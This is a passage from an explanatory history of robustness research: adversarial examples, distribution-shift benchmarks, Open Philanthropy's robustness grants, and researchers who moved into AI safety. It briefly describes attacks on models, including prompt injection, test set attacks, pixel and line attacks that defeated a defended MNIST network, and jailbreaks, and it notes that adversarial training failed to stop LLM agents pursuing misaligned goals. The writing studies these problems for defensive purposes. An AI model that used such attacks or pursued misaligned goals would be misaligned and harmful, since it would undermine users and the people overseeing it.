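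A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, described progress in training models to resist malicious attacks such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Developers increasingly use several layers of safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage. The full report followed in February 2026 and treated errors that occur without an attack separately, as malfunctions. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that models still invent facts, write faulty code and give misleading medical advice, and that no combination of current methods entirely prevents such failures.

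## How did the work widen to distribution shift and reliability?

By 2018, safety researchers were already grouping deliberate attacks and unfamiliar data under one heading. That year, several leading researchers on adversarial examples argued that their field had been studying too narrow a problem. Over the following years, robustness tests expanded from tiny calculated perturbations to include fog, unusual photographs and, by 2026, easy questions that a model usually but not always answers correctly.

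### The knocked-over stop sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined well over fifty papers on defenses. Nearly all limited the attacker to norm-bounded changes to a random test image, and many justified this on security grounds. Gilmer's team, which included Goodfellow, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to use an undetectable change, but found no compelling example.

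The real attackers they described have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but viewers will put up with strange cropping. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can design it from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything. A person who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works from every angle and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind knocks signs down too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

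Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they reviewed was vulnerable to it, and defenses that lowered accuracy on unmodified images made the attack easier.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper gives his view separately. He thought the number of errors mattered less for security than whether an attacker could find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. He suggested choosing a defense based on how often one expects to be attacked. A defense that loses 8 points of accuracy on clean images and gains 60 points on attacked ones raises overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than 8/68 of the inputs, or about 12 percent.

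The team then tested Mądry's MNIST network, the best defense under the usual rules, against an attacker who only had to keep the digit readable. Changing the background pixels reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, typically after about six tries. Goodfellow had proposed the norm-bounded problem hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues concluded that they had not.

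### Birds and bicycles

Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest with no limit on the size of the change. Five of the six authors worked at Google Brain, including Goodfellow and Tom Brown, who had led the work on the toaster sticker. The sixth was Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI. Christiano wanted AI systems that no input could push into causing a catastrophe. The contest held a much simpler system, a classifier, to the similar standard of never making a confident mistake.

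The classifier had to tell birds from bicycles, and it could abstain. To qualify, it had to classify at least 80 percent of a private set of clean pictures correctly, and could abstain on the rest. Attackers received its code and weights and could submit any picture. If at least three human judges agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird, and the classifier labeled it a bicycle, the defense was broken. The first defense to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money.

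People find this task easy, and ordinary networks can get a perfect score on random test pictures. Because the judges labelled each attack picture, the contest did not need a norm bound. This labelling made each attack slower and more expensive to check, so the organizers limited each team to ten attacks a day.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks and intended to start the real contest once defenses could reliably beat them. They warned that beating fixed attacks would prove little and built a worthless defense that stopped two of the three attacks by adding random noise and rounding the output. There appears to be no public record of anyone winning the main prize.

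### Fog, odd photographs and a rebuilt test set

Other researchers removed the attacker altogether. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, observed that many papers used "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness. They wanted to measure average performance on damaged pictures as well as worst-case performance. Their ImageNet-C test applies 15 kinds of damage, such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. For each kind, they compare a network with AlexNet:

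corruption error = 100 × (network's error rates, summed over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed the same way)

ResNet-50, a much newer network, averaged 76.7, compared with 100 for AlexNet by definition. But its error rate on clean photographs was also much lower, at 23.9 percent against AlexNet's 43.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore calculated a second score, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before comparing them. For example, if fog raises AlexNet's error rate from 44 to 80 percent and a newer network's from 24 to 60, the newer network's first score is 75, an apparent improvement. But both error rates rose by 36 points, so its second score is 100. By this second measure, networks had hardly improved since AlexNet.

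ImageNet-A consists of real, unaltered photographs. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* by downloading pictures from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and deleting every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They started with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, for example, and kept 80 after further filtering and checks by hand. The full set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes. A different network, DenseNet-121, classified about 2 percent of them correctly, while the researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90 percent. In a series of frames showing an alligator swimming, classifiers labeled it a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A.

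These pictures fit Goodfellow's broad definition of an adversarial example, since someone chose them because they fool a model. The scores are low partly because of that choice, so they are weak evidence of how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new ImageNet test pictures, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same source, a similar time period and the same instructions to the people who checked the labels. Classifiers were still 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original test set. On a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

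| Network | Accuracy on original ImageNet test | Accuracy on new test |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

The newest networks' scores fell slightly less than those of older networks, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggested that researchers had not simply tuned their networks to the old test pictures over years of competition, since the newest networks should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidates, the original scores returned almost exactly. A later estimate, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, puts the true drop on ImageNet below 3.6 percent. A small difference in how people select pictures can still change a classifier's score by as much as years of research.

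*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected datasets in which the shift comes from actual use. In one, a model has to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. In another, it has to identify animals photographed by cameras in new places. The 23 authors included researchers at a drug company and an agricultural institute as well as machine learning specialists.

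### Are attacks and noise the same problem?

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that researchers on attacks and researchers on corruptions were studying the same weakness. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near some picture. If random noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, then:

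distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues used this formula to predict that an error is close, whereas randomized smoothing uses essentially the same formula to prove that none is. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the predicted distance to the nearest error is 0.23. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 picture is 5.54 away from the original, because the noise adds up over 3,072 values. An attacker who can choose the direction therefore needs a change less than a twentieth as large as the noise.

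Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several by attacking them with PGD. Most errors were about as far away as the formula predicted, which suggests that adversarial examples are no closer than one should expect from a network that makes mistakes in noise. By the same formula, a defense that kept the nearest error 0.5 away, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, would need a network with a flat boundary to make no more than about three mistakes per ten million pictures in that noise.

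If adversarial examples and errors on corrupted images are related, reducing one should help reduce the other. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved the overall score on corrupted images. But on the most severe contrast changes, an adversarially trained network got 55 percent right, compared with 85 percent for an ordinary one. Mądry's MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better on noisy images.

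Several defenses that had failed because they hid their gradients also did no better than ordinary networks on noisy images. Testing them on such images, which requires no attack, would have warned their designers. Corruption tests also have pitfalls. One network classified 57 percent of very noisy ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 10 percent when the same kind of noisy photographs had been saved as compressed JPEG files, a change people can barely see.

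### Effective robustness

A method that helps with artificial noise might not help with images from a new hospital or a different camera. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* by running 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions used altered pictures, and the natural ones used unmodified pictures from a different source. Carlini was a co-author.

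They first had to separate robustness from accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on the ordinary test and 75 percent on the shifted one, while another scores 90 and 76. The second is slightly better on the shifted test but loses 14 points instead of 5. Among models trained without any special robustness method, accuracy on the ordinary test predicted accuracy on a shifted test very well. Taori and colleagues therefore measured how far a model exceeds that prediction:

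effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the ordinary test

For Recht's new ImageNet pictures, the predicted accuracy is roughly 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. A model that scores 80 percent on the original test should score about 68.6 percent on the new one, so if it scores 71 percent, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A method can raise effective robustness even if it lowers both scores, so Taori and colleagues also measured relative robustness, which is how much a method improves accuracy on the shifted test compared with the same model without it.

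Most methods failed these checks. Among models trained with a robustness method or extra data, effective robustness on Recht's pictures correlated only weakly with robustness to synthetic corruptions (0.24) and hardly at all with robustness to norm-bounded attacks (−0.05). Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, and it helped inconsistently. In the best case on Recht's pictures, a model trained with 300 million extra images dropped 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6.

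Adversarial training did help on some tests. Adversarially trained models were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test. But they were so much less accurate overall that ordinary models still did better on those frames. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one adversarially trained model improved both effective robustness and accuracy. Taori and colleagues said their results were not a reason to stop studying adversarial examples, which they considered a real security problem.

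### CLIP

A few months later, OpenAI's CLIP model scored far above the predicted line. CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures paired with text, without training on ImageNet's labels. To classify a photograph, it compares the picture with the names of the possible classes and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

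An ideal model would be as accurate on the shifted tests as on ImageNet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that its zero-shot models closed up to 75 percent of the gap between the two accuracies on seven natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also shows zero-shot CLIP models well above the line on five such shifts.

The CLIP team then trained a simple classifier on the model's features, using ImageNet's training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4 percent, equal to about three years of progress, but average accuracy on the shifted tests fell slightly. Almost all the effective robustness disappeared. The extra accuracy seems to have come from patterns specific to ImageNet, though the team could not say whether CLIP's advantage came from avoiding those patterns, from its varied data or from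 learning with text.

CLIP's results on MNIST suggest that its robustness comes largely from its training data. It got only 88 percent of the handwritten digits right, less than a basic linear classifier working directly on the pixels. The CLIP team searched the training data and found almost no similar images. CLIP may therefore do well on sketches and odd photographs largely because they are common on the internet, which makes them much less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that, outside natural shifts, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard ImageNet models.

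### Right every time

As models trained on very broad data became good at most tasks, some researchers began to study how consistently the models succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 language models 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the models were shown a group of coffee mugs and had to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, they had to name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

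On a single try, the top five models got 96 to 98 percent of the answers right. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8 percent. The best model reached 92.4 percent, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Given four tries, the top five could solve every family, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Some of the drop from the single-try scores is expected, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time.

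Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues had kept only original questions that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries. As with ImageNet-A, this selection probably makes the scores lower than they would be on easy questions in general. The scores still matter to anyone who wants to automate a task that a model must get right thousands of times without supervision.

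### What the wider meaning gained and lost

The wider tests are closer to the conditions in which people use these models, and they revealed failures that the older tests missed. For example, adversarial training makes models worse at recognizing low-contrast images. The wider tests are also much easier to run correctly. Their scores do not depend on the strength of an attack, so anyone who runs a model on a fixed set of foggy pictures should get the same result. Gilmer's and Ford's teams both hoped that such tests would help end the cycle of broken defenses.

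In exchange, researchers gave up a precise definition of the images a network should handle. A norm bound provides one, so it is possible to prove that a network classifies every image within the bound correctly. Nobody can write down the set of all unusual photographs, and *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) calls measuring robustness to every possible corruption an ill-posed problem with no formal description. ImageNet-C covers only part of the range. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) points out that it has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects.

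The word "robust" also became less informative. SimpleBench, a reasoning test for language models, uses "linguistic adversarial robustness" to mean coping with trick questions. Taori's team found that success on one kind of test is often a poor predictor of success on another, so calling a model "robust" means little unless one also names the test.

Most of the newer tests also dropped the attacker who keeps searching. ImageNet-A and Humanity's First Exam are fixed lists of items chosen because they had fooled particular models, and later models can do well on a fixed list without surviving a new search. Scores on ImageNet-A did rise quickly. Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The bird-or-bicycle contest would have allowed any picture and kept the attackers searching. Google DeepMind has brought back some of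 that search with a three-week public hackathon. It offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find new tasks that leading models get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

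## What did safety-minded funders pay for?

While researchers argued over what robustness should mean, Open Philanthropy paid some of them to study it, hoping to make advanced AI safer. From 2018 onwards, it made at least 17 grants for academic research on adversarial robustness, totalling $6.7 million. It had also sponsored Steinhardt's 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was created by Good Ventures, a foundation, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

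### The first inquiries

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reviewed the subject and concluded that few people with real expertise in machine learning were working on it. The organisation had two advisers with that expertise, Dario Amodei, then at Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford. One research area they highlighted was making systems more robust to changes in context.

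The same month, Open Philanthropy asked Peter Eckersley, chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whether any problem in security research was attracting little investment, might take decades to solve, and could become important once AI was far more capable. Two weeks later it asked Steinhardt the same question.

Open Philanthropy's first money in this area was $1,186,000 for a grant competition run by the Future of Life Institute, which Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research. The contribution was meant to let the institute fund more of the strong proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied. According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the first round awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. The winning projects ranged from learning human preferences to keeping weapons under human control.

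Deep learning was under-represented, and Open Philanthropy thought the small budgets might be part of the reason. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn.

### Advisers and authors

In May 2016, the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, gave the fullest statement of its reasons in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, within 20 years, AI would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. He had long considered the risks important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on them so early.

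Conversations about open technical problems had changed his mind. One problem he listed was making machine learning robust to large changes in its inputs, or at least able to detect them. He thought that even if the solutions turned out to be useless, the work could build a community of researchers, which would be difficult "in the absence of concrete technical challenges".

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, appeared a month later and supplied such challenges. Karnofsky wrote that his organisation was very excited about the paper and recommended it to anyone wondering whether research could reduce the risks. Two days later he added a link to it in the part of his May essay where he argued that useful technical work was possible.

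He also disclosed that four of the six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy, so the paper was not an independent second opinion. Amodei and Steinhardt had already recommended work on robustness to changing conditions in 2015, and the paper developed that advice. Karnofsky had listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations in May. To test his views, his team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and spoke with 25. Most seemed generally supportive, but a few prominent people he expected to be sceptical declined to talk.

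The advisers influenced grants too. Amodei sat on the Future of Life Institute's review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those received money. Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, received $1,111,000 in December 2019 for students to work on robustness, value learning and other topics, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*.

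### Seventeen grants

The first of the 17 was a $100,000 gift to Stanford in 2018. It funded machine learning security research by Dan Boneh, a cryptographer, and his PhD student Florian Tramèr. Open Philanthropy explained this gift more fully than most of the later ones. It saw security research, which tests how a model performs in the worst case, as a promising way to ensure that models are "doing the right thing" in general.

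It gave three reasons for the gift. It considered Tramèr a very strong student who was already doing excellent work. It also wrote, "We expect excellent machine learning security work to be very important for AI safety." Finally, it expected more funding for related subjects to move the field in a direction it favoured, and it called the gift "a small nudge".

Most of the later grant pages state the purpose in a single sentence. Thirteen of the grants support robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety", but their pages don't explain how it would do so. The table shortens that phrase to "AI safety" and uses a dash where the funder's page shows no date.

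| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Dan Boneh and Florian Tramèr, Stanford | $100,000 | Machine learning security, for AI safety |
| January 2021 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | AI safety, early-career |
| February 2021 | Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | AI safety |
| February 2021 | Wieland Brendel, Tübingen | $590,000 | AI safety, early-career |
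| February 2021 | Dawn Song, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | AI safety |
| February 2021 | Matthias Hein, Tübingen | $300,000 | AI safety |
| May 2021 | Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | AI safety |
| August 2021 | Dimitris Tsipras, Stanford | $330,792 | AI safety, early-career |
| August 2021 | Shibani Santurkar, Stanford | $330,792 | AI safety, early-career |
| August 2021 | Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | AI safety, early-career |
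| August 2021 | Aditi Raghunathan, UC Berkeley | $87,829 | AI safety, postdoctoral |
| July 2022 | Aditi Raghunathan, Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Research on adversarial examples |
| August 2022 | Chaowei Xiao, Arizona State | $200,000 | Robustness of machine learning systems |
| January 2023 | Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Robustness of AI systems |
| February 2023 | Matthias Bethge, Tübingen | $575,000 | AI safety |
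| — | Ludwig Schmidt, Washington | $730,000 | AI safety, early-career |
| — | David Wagner, UC Berkeley | $330,000 | AI safety |
| | **Total** | **$6,706,648** | |

Many of the researchers Open Philanthropy funded had already done influential work on adversarial examples. The largest grant went to Mądry, whose 2017 paper described a training method that underlies most leading defenses, and the second largest went to Schmidt, a co-author of that paper. Open Philanthropy also supported Kolter, who had helped develop certified defenses, and Wagner, who had broken many defenses with Carlini. Tramèr, Brendel and Mądry were three of the four researchers who got past thirteen defenses in 2020. Catherine Olsson, who helped create the bird-or-bicycle contest, investigated nine of the grants for Open Philanthropy.

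Some grants covered more than deliberate attacks. Jia's grant also covers generalization to data unlike the training data, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. The record of Santurkar's grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), which copies the funder's database.

The total depends on what counts as a robustness grant. It leaves out Steinhardt's $1,111,000, because his students could work on several subjects. It also leaves out $150,000 for the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which planned to classify known attacks, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berryville Institute of Machine Learning — Machine Learning Security Research*. Open Philanthropy gave Purdue University $170,000 to make language models more resistant to attack, and gave $45,000 for a new kind of adversarial training for language models. The smallest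 payment was $2,351, which Open Philanthropy used to reimburse Steinhardt and three others for the technology costs of a study on attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. With all of these included, the total is about $8.2 million.

PhD fellowships cost more than the 17 grants. The classes of 2019 to 2022 received about $7.5 million for 33 students, based on figures in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class*. The fellows worked on many parts of machine learning. The 2022 class included Maksym Andriushchenko, who had helped develop RobustBench, and Adam Gleave, who had built game-playing AI systems that beat others by behaving in seemingly random ways.

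### What $6.7 million could change

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* reports a 2017 grant of $1,337,600 for four years of safety research by Liang and three students, or about $111,000 per student per year. At that rate, $6.7 million pays for about 60 student-years, or 20 students for three years each. A typical robustness grant of $330,000 over three years covers one student. Smaller grants sometimes supported more students. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* describes $114,000 as covering salaries and other costs for two.

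These sums could not have created the field. Ten of the grants, worth $4.3 million, date from 2021, and researchers had already published more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples by 2020. The 2015 question was about subjects that attracted little investment, which hardly described adversarial robustness by 2020.

The grants are more likely to have mattered to researchers starting out. Six grants, worth almost $2.6 million, supported "early-career" research. A new professor usually has fewer other sources of funding than someone like Mądry, so a grant is more likely to decide what the new lab studies. Even then, the money may go unspent for a long time. An update to Good Ventures' *Arizona State University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, written 19 months after the award, shows that Xiao's three-year, $200,000 grant still had $180,707 left when he changed universities.

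A year and a half into the Future of Life Institute projects, Open Philanthropy published an assessment of its contribution. It had become more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Its later robustness grants carried the same risk, because most recipients were already working on robustness. But Open Philanthropy wanted more robustness research, so funding people to continue their work could still be useful if nobody else would have paid for it.

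The assessment was otherwise cautiously positive. Open Philanthropy's program officer thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. The institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by its grantees and 87 workshops that they had organised or attended. Open Philanthropy thought the competition had made AI safety research seem more legitimate, but that its own share of the credit was probably small, since the competition would have gone ahead without it. It was also surprised at how cheap many of the projects were. They averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it expected a single graduate student to cost.

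The pages for the 17 robustness grants contain no such assessment, no measures of success and, apart from the note on Xiao's move, no information about what happened afterwards. They also include no requirement that recipients take an interest in advanced AI. The fellowship, by contrast, selected students partly for their interest in making AI's long-term effects "a central focus of their research" and encouraged them to form a community. A funder who wanted to turn robustness researchers into safety researchers could expect more per dollar from the fellowship.

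### Government money

The US government paid for similar research for more immediate reasons. DARPA (2019), the defense research agency, created a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defenses protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance. Its announcement repeated the mistaken story that an altered stop sign had tricked a self-driving car. In a program description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), DARPA also wrote that the field seemed "increasingly pessimistic" about defenses.

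The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 alone, about one and a half times the combined value of all 17 Open Philanthropy grants, according to DefenseScoop (2024). It requested nothing for 2025 because the program was ending. GARD had produced new algorithms, some with Google researchers, and open-source tools that the Pentagon's AI office could adapt for military use.

With that much public money available, a private funder added little to the amount of robustness research. It could have more influence over who did the research and whether they connected it with advanced AI. Small grants can also affect what governments fund. The National Science Foundation consulted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, about a call for proposals, partly because of a Future of Life Institute open letter on AI research. Russell argued for language like that of the institute's grant competition.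 Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like him might have more influence on government calls than it had expected, though it was not sure that the competition itself had led the foundation to consult him.

### From image classifiers to language models

The latest dated grants in the table are from early 2023. Open Philanthropy's later funding for adversarial research was much larger and went mainly to work on language models. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, about six times the value of the 17 grants. It listed 21 research areas, none of them about image classifiers.

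Adversarial machine learning came first on the list, and Open Philanthropy explained the purpose of this work much better in the call than it had on the 2021 grant pages. One team tries to make a model follow a safety rule very reliably, and another searches for cases where the model breaks it. Open Philanthropy considered this kind of contest necessary to make catastrophic failure unlikely. This resembles the worst-case reasoning behind the Boneh and Tramèr gift, but the call also specified what kind of failure applicants should look for.

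In the call, Open Philanthropy was less hopeful about adversarial training, the standard defense, which it said had "failed to create LLM [large language model] agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals". It therefore asked for alternatives such as latent adversarial training, which perturbs the signals inside a network instead of its input. It also wanted ways to estimate the probability of failures too rare for random testing to find.

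Some earlier recipients received money for the new subjects. In September 2024, according to Good Ventures' *ETH Zürich — LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark*, Tramèr's group received $130,000 to measure whether language models can break published defenses on their own, work that he and Carlini had done by hand. Longterm Wiki lists $584,108 in May 2025 for other researchers at Carnegie Mellon to develop "robust unlearning", which aims to permanently remove particular knowledge from a model. A month later, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, Dawn Song's group at Berkeley received $3,390,000 to measure how well language models can carry out cyberattacks. That is more than ten times her 2021 grant for adversarial robustness.

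## Which researchers moved into AI safety?

Several researchers known for their work on adversarial examples now work on the safety of advanced AI. What is known of their careers mostly suggests that they came to safety for reasons other than their robustness research. Some were already worried about advanced AI when they took up robustness. The researcher whose change of mind is best documented spent years attacking classifiers without sharing that worry, and became concerned only when language models became powerful.

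### Worried before they began

Jacob Steinhardt was a PhD student at Stanford in 2015 when he set out his concerns in an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. It dealt partly with systems that would outperform people in all or nearly all domains, and he hoped it would encourage other AI researchers to explain their own views in detail. A year later, he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and colleagues. His research on adversarial examples came after the essay and included one of the two certified defenses of 2018, which he developed with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang.

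Steinhardt later worked at OpenAI and became a professor at Berkeley. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he also runs Transluce, a nonprofit lab launched in October 2024 that builds open-source tools for analysing AI systems. He still held the Berkeley and Transluce posts in 2026. Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists robustness and security among his research topics, along with reward specification and learning human values. Robustness seems to have been part of a safety programme he already had in mind.

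Dan Hendrycks probably also had advanced AI in mind before he chose to work on robustness. The evidence is *The Prophet from Missouri* (2025), a profile on a personal blog, which reports that Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, advised Hendrycks to go into AI because it could be one of the best ways to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks started his PhD at Berkeley in 2018, with Steinhardt and the security researcher Dawn Song as his advisers, and soon produced the ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A tests. In the talk *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, he argues for robustness on the same grounds as in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", that learned objectives must withstand the systems trained on them.

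In 2022 Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes him as the center's executive director. The next year he also became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, although the center had warned in its newsletter that a new company would increase competition and leave less time for safety. He told TIME, for its profile *Dan Hendrycks*, that the warning still stood and that his graduate research on safety had helped him get the position. His motive for working on safety predated that research.

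Adam Gleave worked on alignment before he studied adversarial attacks. He published his attacks on game-playing systems in 2019, while he was a PhD student of Stuart Russell, whose centre at Berkeley studies how to build AI that does what people want. In 2022 he co-founded the research organisation FAR AI. Gleave (2024) explains in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* why he studies attacks. He thinks society can cope with jailbreaks that steal passwords or spread false information, because computer security has long dealt with such problems. He is more concerned that the first models able to cause large-scale harm may still be vulnerable to simple tricks.

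### A sceptic changes his mind

Nicholas Carlini has described his change of mind in more detail than the other researchers in this section. He joined Google Brain in 2018, straight after a PhD in which he and David Wagner broke many defenses against adversarial examples. The following year, OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, an early language model it had been cautious about releasing. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls going as Google's representative to argue that this caution was unreasonable. He still thinks he was right about GPT-2, but for the wrong reason. In his view, the model was harmless because it was incompetent, and the people at the dinner who worried about its successors had the better argument.

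For years afterwards he thought of language models as "fun toys". The phrase comes from one of his 2025 posts, and *fun toys* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, takes its title from it. He had been fairly sure that training a model to predict the next word could not give it an internal picture of the world or keep it coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He then wrote that he had been wrong.

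Co-writing a safety agenda is weak evidence that someone has changed field. Nicholas Carlini was second author, with Hendrycks and colleagues, on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" in 2021, though by his own account he had recently been unworried about AI risk. Three years later, in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he introduced himself to alignment researchers as "a computer security person" who probably knew less about alignment than almost anyone in the room.

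In March 2025 Carlini left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. He gives two reasons in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025). DeepMind's leadership had made it increasingly hard to publish research on security flaws, which he thinks should be open by default. He also wanted to influence large models before their release, which meant working where they are trained. He had considered starting a security nonprofit, for which he had several potential funders, and briefly thought about a university post. Anthropic was easier to leave if it went badly, so he committed to one year. He did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, though he added that he was very uncertain.

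Carlini (2025) writes in *Are large language models worth it?* that by November 2025 he was spending about half his time on risks he would once have called science fiction. Two or three years earlier, he had spent nearly all of it on adversarial examples, data poisoning and similar attacks. He does not regret those years, but he no longer thinks anyone needed to worry much about an attacker who makes a classifier label a picture of a cat as guacamole.

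The new half of his work is still close to security and concerns human attackers. He measures how well language models can find and exploit flaws in software, and he studies how to stop people from using jailbreaks to get help with biological weapons. He writes that he doesn't know how to do useful research on misalignment, where the model itself is the danger, and encourages people who do know to work on it. He also points out that he benefits financially if language models succeed, which is relevant to his explanation of why he works at a company that builds them.

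Carlini stayed longer than the year. Wilson and Gray (2026) introduced him as an Anthropic researcher in *Feature Interview* in April. Willison, in *12 posts tagged "nicholas-carlini"*, relays reports that in June he was one of three Anthropic staff due to meet officials at the US Commerce Department.

Carlini knew as much as anyone about how neural networks fail, but for most of a decade he didn't worry about advanced AI because he didn't expect the networks to be capable of much. The progress of language models changed that expectation. Nothing in his account suggests that adversarial examples persuaded him to worry, but his experience with attacks then made him useful in AI safety.

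### Professors and AI companies

Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor whose group developed the standard form of adversarial training, took the most senior safety post of anyone in this history. He set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. The team's task was to track, forecast and help protect against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to his biography, quoted in NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

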